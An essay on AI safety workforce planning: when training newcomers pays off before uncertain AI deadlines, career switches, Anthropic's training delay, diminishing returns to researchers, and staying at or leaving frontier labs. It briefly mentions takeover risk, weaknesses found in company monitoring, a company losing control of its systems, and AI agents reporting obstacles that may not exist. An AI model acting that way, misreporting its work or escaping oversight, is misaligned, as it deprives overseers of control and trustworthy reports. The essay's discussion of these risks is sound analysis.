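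Agents could also make newcomers easier to train. At OpenAI, researchers ask fewer questions in an internal help channel, and one team has stopped holding its staffed support sessions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. If agents can answer a newcomer's routine questions, a mentor can spend the weekly meeting on whether the project makes sense. A fellow who can test an idea in a day instead of a week also sees more ideas fail, and so may develop judgement sooner. But people who never debug an experiment themselves may not learn to recognise a wrong result.

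Checking agents' work could replace some of the disappearing junior jobs. A newcomer can rerun an experiment, check whether a reported obstacle exists, or compare two agents' answers, then take the doubtful cases to someone senior. Fellowships could teach this by planting known errors in agents' output and recording which ones each fellow finds. Mentors' ratings of fellows are noisy, but this exercise can be scored objectively, so the results would also help employers judge whom to trust to supervise agents.

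## When does training a newcomer pay off before a deadline?

A newcomer takes up experts' time before contributing anything. Training is therefore worthwhile only if the newcomer then works long enough before the deadline to make up for that time. The deadline here is the date after which human safety work makes little difference, either because AI does the work better or because it is too late to change the outcome. Forecasts of AI's abilities are only a rough guide to that date.

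### The break-even rule

Suppose training a newcomer costs a mentor *c* months of work. The newcomer needs *r* months to become useful and then produces a fraction *q* of the mentor's output. If the deadline is *T* months away, the net gain, measured in months of a mentor's work, is

*q(T − r) − c,*

and the training pays if

*T > r + c/q.*

With *r* = 6, *c* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, the newcomer starts contributing after six months and needs four more to make up for the two months the mentor spent, so the training breaks even after ten months. The table gives the break-even time for other made-up but plausible numbers.

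| Newcomer | r | c | q | Break-even | Net gain after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 months | 7 |
| Needs twice as much of the mentor's time | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 14 months | 5 |
| Produces half as much | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 14 months | 2.5 |
| Takes a year to become useful | 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 months | 4 |
| Experienced engineer | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | about 4 months | 15.8 |

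Doubling the time a mentor spends on a newcomer delays the break-even point as much as halving the newcomer's output, but low output does more harm in the long run because it continues every month. A programme that expects to have at least two years before the deadline should therefore give more weight to how good its newcomers become than to how much help they need at first.

In a fellowship, most of the wait before training produces a net gain may come from the newcomer's ramp-up time rather than the mentor's time. Three hours of mentoring a week for twelve weeks adds up to about a quarter of a working month, and a newcomer with half a mentor's output makes up for that in two weeks. The rule leaves out salaries, people who leave the field, and AI agents, which could make either the mentor's time or the newcomer's help more valuable.

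### When nobody knows the deadline

If the deadline is certain to be nine months away, training in the first example loses half a month of a mentor's work. Now suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the deadline is three months away and a 25 per cent chance that it is 27 months away. The average is still nine months. If the mentor has already spent the two months when the early deadline arrives, the expected gain is

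*0.25 × 8.5 − 0.75 × 2 ≈ 0.6 months.*

Training is now worthwhile on average, even though it fails three times in four, because the loss is at most the mentor's two months, while the gain keeps growing for as long as the newcomer can work. Two people who agree on the average deadline can therefore reach opposite conclusions about training.

In this calculation, a month of expert work is equally valuable whether the deadline is close or distant. If it is worth 50% more when the deadline is close, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain, and the mentor should do research instead. The decision therefore depends on how much work is worth under each deadline as well as how likely each deadline is.

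Real forecasts are very spread out. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and his median was 2030. But he gave about a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within a year and another 10 per cent that it would take more than 25 years. A newcomer who needed ten months to break even would have had roughly a nine in ten chance of doing so before such AI arrived.

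Some forecasts have since moved earlier. In November, Mowshowitz put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. Suppose the chance is 45 per cent, and that training started in January 2027 is a complete loss if such AI arrives that year. If the deadline otherwise falls at the end of 2028, the first example still has an expected gain of about three months of a mentor's work. Assuming a complete loss is pessimistic, since Mowshowitz thinks humanity is unlikely to pass a point of no return in 2027.

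### When newcomers train others

A newcomer who becomes a mentor can repay the original training several times over, but only much later. Suppose the newcomer in the first example can train someone else after 18 months. This takes two months of the newcomer's time, which costs one month of a mentor's output. The second newcomer becomes useful six months later and repays that cost in another two, so the second round breaks even after

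*18 + 6 + 2 = 26 months.*

If the deadline is two years away, the first newcomer should keep doing research, because training a successor would lose a month of a mentor's work. If it is four years away, the first newcomer adds 19 months of a mentor's work and the successor adds another 11. The deadline therefore affects both whether to train a newcomer and what the newcomer should do after training.

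### Early capacity, late research

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that building capacity is usually most valuable early, while direct research is usually most valuable late. His main reason for delaying direct research was what he called nearsightedness. People working on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or spend years on something that later tools will make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done when he was writing was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

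Other work gains from an early start. An organisation that is heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. Someone who learns a useful skill early has more years to use it. Building a movement can benefit even more from starting early, because each recruit may bring in others. Ord suggested that one early hour of this work could produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord was planning for a deadline decades away. He cited a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading AI researchers by 2050. Technical AI safety has recently grown by 20 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 21 to 25 years, which would have fitted his timetable. In four years, the same growth turns one hour into only 2.1 to 2.4 hours.

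His argument also depends on growth continuing and recruits staying. Ord warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. The case for postponing research is also weaker once researchers can see the systems they need to make safe. They can already test many safety methods on AI agents that companies use every day, although future systems may behave differently.

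Ord's reasoning therefore implies that a near deadline shifts the balance towards direct work. He expected the best career advice to move over the decades from building a movement towards specialist research. He also saw reasons to do some research early, such as finding out whether a risk was real or attracting academics. Research that must be done in sequential stages also needs an early start, because adding people at the end can't make up for lost time. He was least certain about this last point, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

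### The appeal to switch in 2027

In a 30 November 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez asked people who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She included people already working on global health or animal welfare, whose work she had previously hesitated to interrupt. She thinks 2027 could be the last year when most people can influence the outcome, though she accepts there may be more time.

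Rodriguez relied partly on a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's team for projects that would help if transformative AI arrives soon. If switching takes three months and a year remains, a person has nine useful months. Waiting a month before starting would lose about 11 per cent of that time. With five years left, the same wait would lose less than 2 per cent.

Zabel's calculation leaves out supervision. If the newcomer produces half a mentor's output and takes up two months of a mentor's time, the nine months yield a net gain equal to only 2.5 months of a mentor's work. A month's delay reduces this to 2, a loss of 20 per cent. With supervision included, a delay loses a larger share of the gain, but the switch is also less valuable. Three months is also optimistic for anyone who faces the slow hiring that earlier career-changers described.

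Zabel recommends work that can have an effect quickly, such as influencing AI companies, working on policy that can move fast, or doing safety research that can produce useful results early. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommended. These funding ties don't make the arithmetic wrong, but they mean the appeal and the list of priorities are not independent endorsements of the same plan.

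### Which deadline to plan for

Planning for a short deadline is attractive even to people who think a long one is more likely. If AI advances quickly, fewer people will have had time to help, so each person may matter more. The systems would also resemble today's, which makes them easier to plan for. If progress is slow, people can move to longer projects later.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges part of this case. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, compared how much good a person could do in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world was. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. One of the note's two contributors estimated that value to be 29 per cent higher in the 2035 world than in the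 2027 one, and the other estimated 54 per cent.

Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field may well manage that, so they should concentrate on short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Outreach to school and university students also seems much less valuable if the deadline is 2027. These estimates are fragile, and Forethought admits that their order could have been different if it had made them on another day.

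A newcomer falls between these groups. If training starts in January 2027, the net gain in the first example is one month of a mentor's work by the end of 2027 and 49 months by the end of 2035. The later months are probably worth less each, because the field should be larger by then. At the 10 to 25 per cent yearly growth that Forethought considers plausible for its wider community, resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. Even so, most of the value of training comes from the world with the later deadline, unless that world is very unlikely.

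This also limits the argument that people can postpone long-term work. A researcher can postpone an experiment, but a field that starts training people in 2031 won't have the mentors it would have gained by starting in 2027. Training that makes someone useful within six months is a good choice under either deadline, but encouraging a 16-year-old to choose a relevant degree helps only under the later one.

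In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that slow projects may still finish in time. He gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He lists doctorates, major career changes and training promising students among the projects that may take years to produce results. One reader thought there was about an even chance of fully automated AI research within five years. If that is the deadline, a five-year project must be twice as valuable as a quick alternative to be worth choosing, compared with 1.25 times as valuable on Ord's estimate.

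The reader also argued that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if there turns out to be more time, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if there turns out to be less. Ord accepts that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, according to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, but still wants a balanced portfolio. Their disagreement matters much more for doctorates and student outreach than for a fellowship that makes a capable person useful within months.

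A funder can hedge across possible timelines more easily than an individual can. Coefficient Giving runs Zabel's team alongside teams organised by subject, which spread their work across those timelines. One person can't both start a doctorate and work full time on an urgent policy campaign in 2027.

### If the new job never comes

The break-even rule assumes that training leads to useful work, so it ignores the risk people take when they answer the appeal. Rodriguez warns that applicants may hear nothing back. Her colleagues who advise career-changers report that many people drop out once they see how much effort a switch requires.

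Suppose someone stops their current work for *s* months to look for a safety job, finds one with probability *p*, and otherwise returns to the old job. The attempt is worthwhile if the safety job is more than

*1 + s / (p(T − s))*

times as valuable per month as the current one.

| Deadline | Length of search | 50% chance of a job | 20% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 4.3 times |
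| 12 months | 8 months | 5 times | 11 times | 21 times |
| 60 months | 3 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 60 months | 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |

A short deadline makes safety work more urgent, but it leaves less time to recover from a failed job search. People with a low chance of success should therefore start looking before they leave their current job. Rodriguez passes on similar advice from Calum Best, who hesitated for two years before leaving global health and suggests beginning with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading.

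Some people who switch to AI safety can't return to their previous careers. 80,000 Hours warns in *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* that early-career academics who switch will probably weaken their academic job prospects. Unless employers also take on more people, extra applicants mostly lead to more rejections and more work for employers.

### Would a slower pace of AI development help?

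Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory.

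A six-week delay to one training run delays everything else by less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the deadline did move by the full six weeks, a newcomer with nine months would have more than ten, which in the first example would turn a loss of half a month into a gain of about 0.2 months.

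Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make AI more capable, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that such a rule applies throughout the coming acceleration in AI research. The last column of the table shows how much extra work each trained newcomer, producing half as much as a mentor, could do if the deadline moved by that amount.

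| Measure | Estimated delay | Extra months of a mentor's work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to training | 2 to 3 days | about 0.04 |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months | 1 to 2.5 |

In the last two rows, the shorter delays are for full automation of AI research and the longer ones are for automation of nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their result is not an independent check. The delays are limited because companies can continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

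A six-week delay is more useful for moving experienced people than for training newcomers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Someone who already knows the systems might take up half a month of an expert's time, become useful after a month and then produce 80 per cent of an expert's output. That person would make up for the expert's lost time about seven weeks after moving, which is roughly the length of the delay.

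A single company can rarely wait much longer without falling behind. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that earlier in 2026 OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks, but she argues that competition discourages any company from slowing down first.

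Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A delay that long would greatly strengthen the case for training. If a two-year deadline became a four-year one, the newcomer in the first example would add 19 months of a mentor's work instead of seven, and would have time to train a successor who added 11 more.

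## Does a larger workforce make AI safer?

The case for recruiting more people depends on three claims: that there are useful safety problems nobody is working on, that more people would solve more of them, and that AI companies or governments would use the solutions. If any of these is false, a larger workforce will produce more research without making AI safer.

### Are useful problems waiting?

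The field has plenty of unsolved problems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describes AI's abilities accelerating while methods of reducing the risks fail to keep up, according to Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, said in September that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not on track to do so, according to Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026).

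But hiring more people to work on an unsolved problem makes sense only if they can make progress on it. Testers from METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring within three weeks, so that kind of work clearly has room for more people. It is much less clear what a hundred more people could do about superintelligence. If Tsimerman is right that nobody yet has the right ideas, each new person adds a small and unknown chance of finding one.

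### How much do extra researchers add?

Ten people looking for the same flaw won't find ten times as many flaws. Economists often allow for this with a formula from Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

*growth rate of knowledge = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.*

*A* is the existing stock of knowledge, *I* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes whether progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and *λ* describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this duplication "stepping on toes". For example, two people may unknowingly make the same improvement to an inkjet printer, or two companies may race for the same patent.

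For a given stock of knowledge, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their total output by 2^*λ*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a *λ* of 0.75. At that value, twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times as much, and one extra researcher adds three quarters of what the average researcher produces.

| λ | Output with twice the staff | Output with ten times the staff | Staff needed to double output |
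|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 (no duplication) | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |

Estimates for research in general cover most of this range. Jones and Williams worked out a plausible minimum from the return on research spending (at least 30 per cent), its share of output (at least 2.2 per cent) and the yearly growth of productivity (1.25 per cent):

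*λ ≥ 0.30 × 0.022 ÷ 0.0125 ≈ 0.5.*

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many earlier studies and found an average estimate of only about 0.2, with some sign that journals had favoured certain results. The average was higher for studies that measured research by the number of workers. This fits Goolsbee's finding that some extra spending only raises pay, which means estimates based on spending understate what extra people achieve.

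Data on how research input affects progress are poor even for well-studied industries. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input predicts progress better than assuming that input makes no difference. This is probably due more to poor measurements than to researchers having no effect.

There is no well-known estimate of *λ* for AI safety, where even the headcount is disputed and there is no agreed measure of output. Duplication could be low because the field is small compared with its problems, or high because companies keep results from one another. Some duplication is useful, since a second team testing the same model may catch what the first one missed.

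If *λ* is 0.75, a workforce that grows by 20 to 25 per cent a year increases its output by only about 15 to 18 per cent a year. Doubling output would take four to five years, unless AI agents or better methods also made each researcher more productive.

### Weaker recruits and crowded topics

Fast growth may also bring in less able people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, while the share of workers in research tripled. Part of the evidence is that people who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers were less able. The paper also cites a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the government expanded enrolment.

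Even so, three times as many researchers with about half the average ability have roughly 1.5 times the total ability. Pay is also a doubtful measure of ability in AI safety, where some good researchers accept less money to do work they think matters. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Ekerdt and Wu argue that falling ability explains about half of what looks like duplication. Applying a low *λ* and then making a further deduction for weaker recruits may therefore count the same loss twice.

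Adding up researchers' abilities leaves out one kind of harm. If typical researchers can't tell a sound result from a weak one, weak work gets attention and other people build on it. The physics boom is a warning, because larger classes gave students less practice in asking what their calculations meant. The best protection is enough supervision. Stricter admission would help less, because programmes can't measure applicants' ability very precisely.

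Newcomers may also crowd into subjects that are already popular, because fellowship places depend on the interests of available mentors. Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over four equally important topics, and *λ* is 0.75 within each. The table shows what happens when another 100 arrive.

| Where the newcomers go | Increase in total output |
|---|---|
| All to one of the four topics | 59% |
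| Evenly across the four topics | 68% |
| Evenly across four new topics | 100% |

In this example, the field loses surprisingly little when researchers follow fashion, and much more when they fail to open new topics. Opening new topics takes people who can set a research agenda, so a field that recruits only people to run experiments will reach diminishing returns sooner.

### Do companies use the results?

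Companies use some safety research on a large scale. Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and is now a standard part of making a chatbot. Companies also run monitors on their AI agents and train models to have a particular character.

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers how AI companies apply safety training the most important thing their employees know and outsiders don't. He notes that very little is public about how companies carry out character training, or how they combine safety training with the training that makes models more capable. A nonprofit may therefore spend a year on a method without learning whether any company has tried it, or why it failed.

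Methods that also improve the product have the best chance of adoption. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) says that companies have given safety research a lower priority, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Human feedback made chatbots more pleasant to use, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. They have no such reason to adopt a safeguard that makes a model slower or delays its release. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run shows that a company will sometimes accept a setback, though this one is small.

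The number of engineers who can build safety methods into products also matters. Suppose researchers produce ten usable methods a year and a company has time to implement six. If twice as many researchers produce 17, the company still implements six. It can choose better ones, but the gain is much smaller than the increase in research. In that situation, moving a few product engineers to safety would do more good than training more researchers.

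Laws can create demand for evaluators' methods even when a good evaluation earns a company nothing. California's SB 53, for example, already makes companies report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally, according to Shlegeris.

### When safety training helps build stronger AI

Training on human feedback is also the best-known example of safety work making AI more capable. It helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between companies. Techniques for understanding how a model works, or for getting it to follow instructions, can be just as useful to companies selling the model as to safety researchers.

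Someone who learns to run experiments on language models for safety research can also take a better-paid job making the models more powerful. Anthropic's 2026 fellowships include reinforcement learning and model performance as well as safety. Programmes that recruit on prestige probably lose more people to capabilities work than those that select for commitment to safety.

The number of people who train in AI safety but go on to make models more capable may matter less than it seems, because so many people already do that work. The four companies that Glass.ai studied had about 373 safety staff. Suppose another 2,000 of their employees work on capabilities, and training programmes send these companies 100 people, half of whom work on safety and half on capabilities. Safety staff increase by 13 per cent and capabilities staff by 2.5 per cent. The training does net harm only if a 1 per cent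 increase in capabilities staff does over five times as much harm as a 1 per cent increase in safety staff does good. The companies would also have filled many of the 50 capabilities posts without the programmes.

This reply is weaker when ideas spill over rather than people, because a published method can speed up every company at once, while an engineer who moves from safety to capabilities work adds only one person. Programme organisers worried about spill-over should therefore focus more on which projects they support and which results they publish than on where each graduate goes.

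### Who is left to check the companies?

AI companies hire many of the people who could otherwise examine them from outside. Joe Carlsmith took this concern seriously in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), before moving from the funder now called Coefficient Giving to help design Claude's character. He accepted that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company.

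Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but he negotiated the freedom to publish on anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would regard losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. A new graduate without his reputation probably can't ask for such terms. Carlsmith also acknowledged that owning shares might make him less inclined to push for things that would harm the company's business.

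Some experts leave AI companies for outside organisations and take their knowledge of the companies with them. Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, thinks there will be no political will to restrain AI development while outsiders can't see the most advanced work. He warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Former employees know what to look for and whom to ask, so time inside a company can improve later scrutiny, but only if they leave and outside organisations can afford to hire them.

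### Stay or leave?

In an October 2026 letter addressed partly to researchers he trained, Bengio wrote that for anyone who truly prioritises safety, "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". He concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that their work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and he rejects the claim that a company must win that race because a rival or China would behave worse. He says he once fell into motivated reasoning himself, believing what let him continue the work he loved.

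Bengio also offers an alternative in LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. That month, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it. He says LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. This gives him an interest in recruiting, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

Carlsmith shares much of Bengio's alarm. He thinks the chance that AI destroys humanity's future is at least 10%, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined Anthropic anyway, because a slowdown only provides more time, and somebody has to use that time to make AI safe. Companies are also unusually well placed to share evidence of danger, set an example in testing and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. Even if it did more harm than good, he argues,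 a particular job there could still be worth doing.

Events in September 2026 gave both sides some support. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that staff had been saying the same thing privately, and that some then urged top executives to pause. Within days, OpenAI's Altman told employees he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, and Anthropic's Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Until Coxon left, private concern had achieved little that outsiders could see. But his resignation carried weight because he had worked inside, and colleagues who stayed could press the point with management.

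Some people stay at AI companies to raise the alarm at a critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that this is unlikely to work, because companies will probably reserve the most important information for senior staff, and an employee can raise the alarm only once. The evidence would also have to be clear enough to convince people.

Inside information is currently worth less than many people might expect. Shlegeris guesses that, for a well-connected researcher, it is worth about as much as seeing semi-public information 2.5 months early. Most outsiders would gain more. He expects the advantage to grow if one company pulls far ahead and stops releasing its best models. Researchers who had already left might then be unable to find out what was happening, and the company's employees might not be free to tell anyone.
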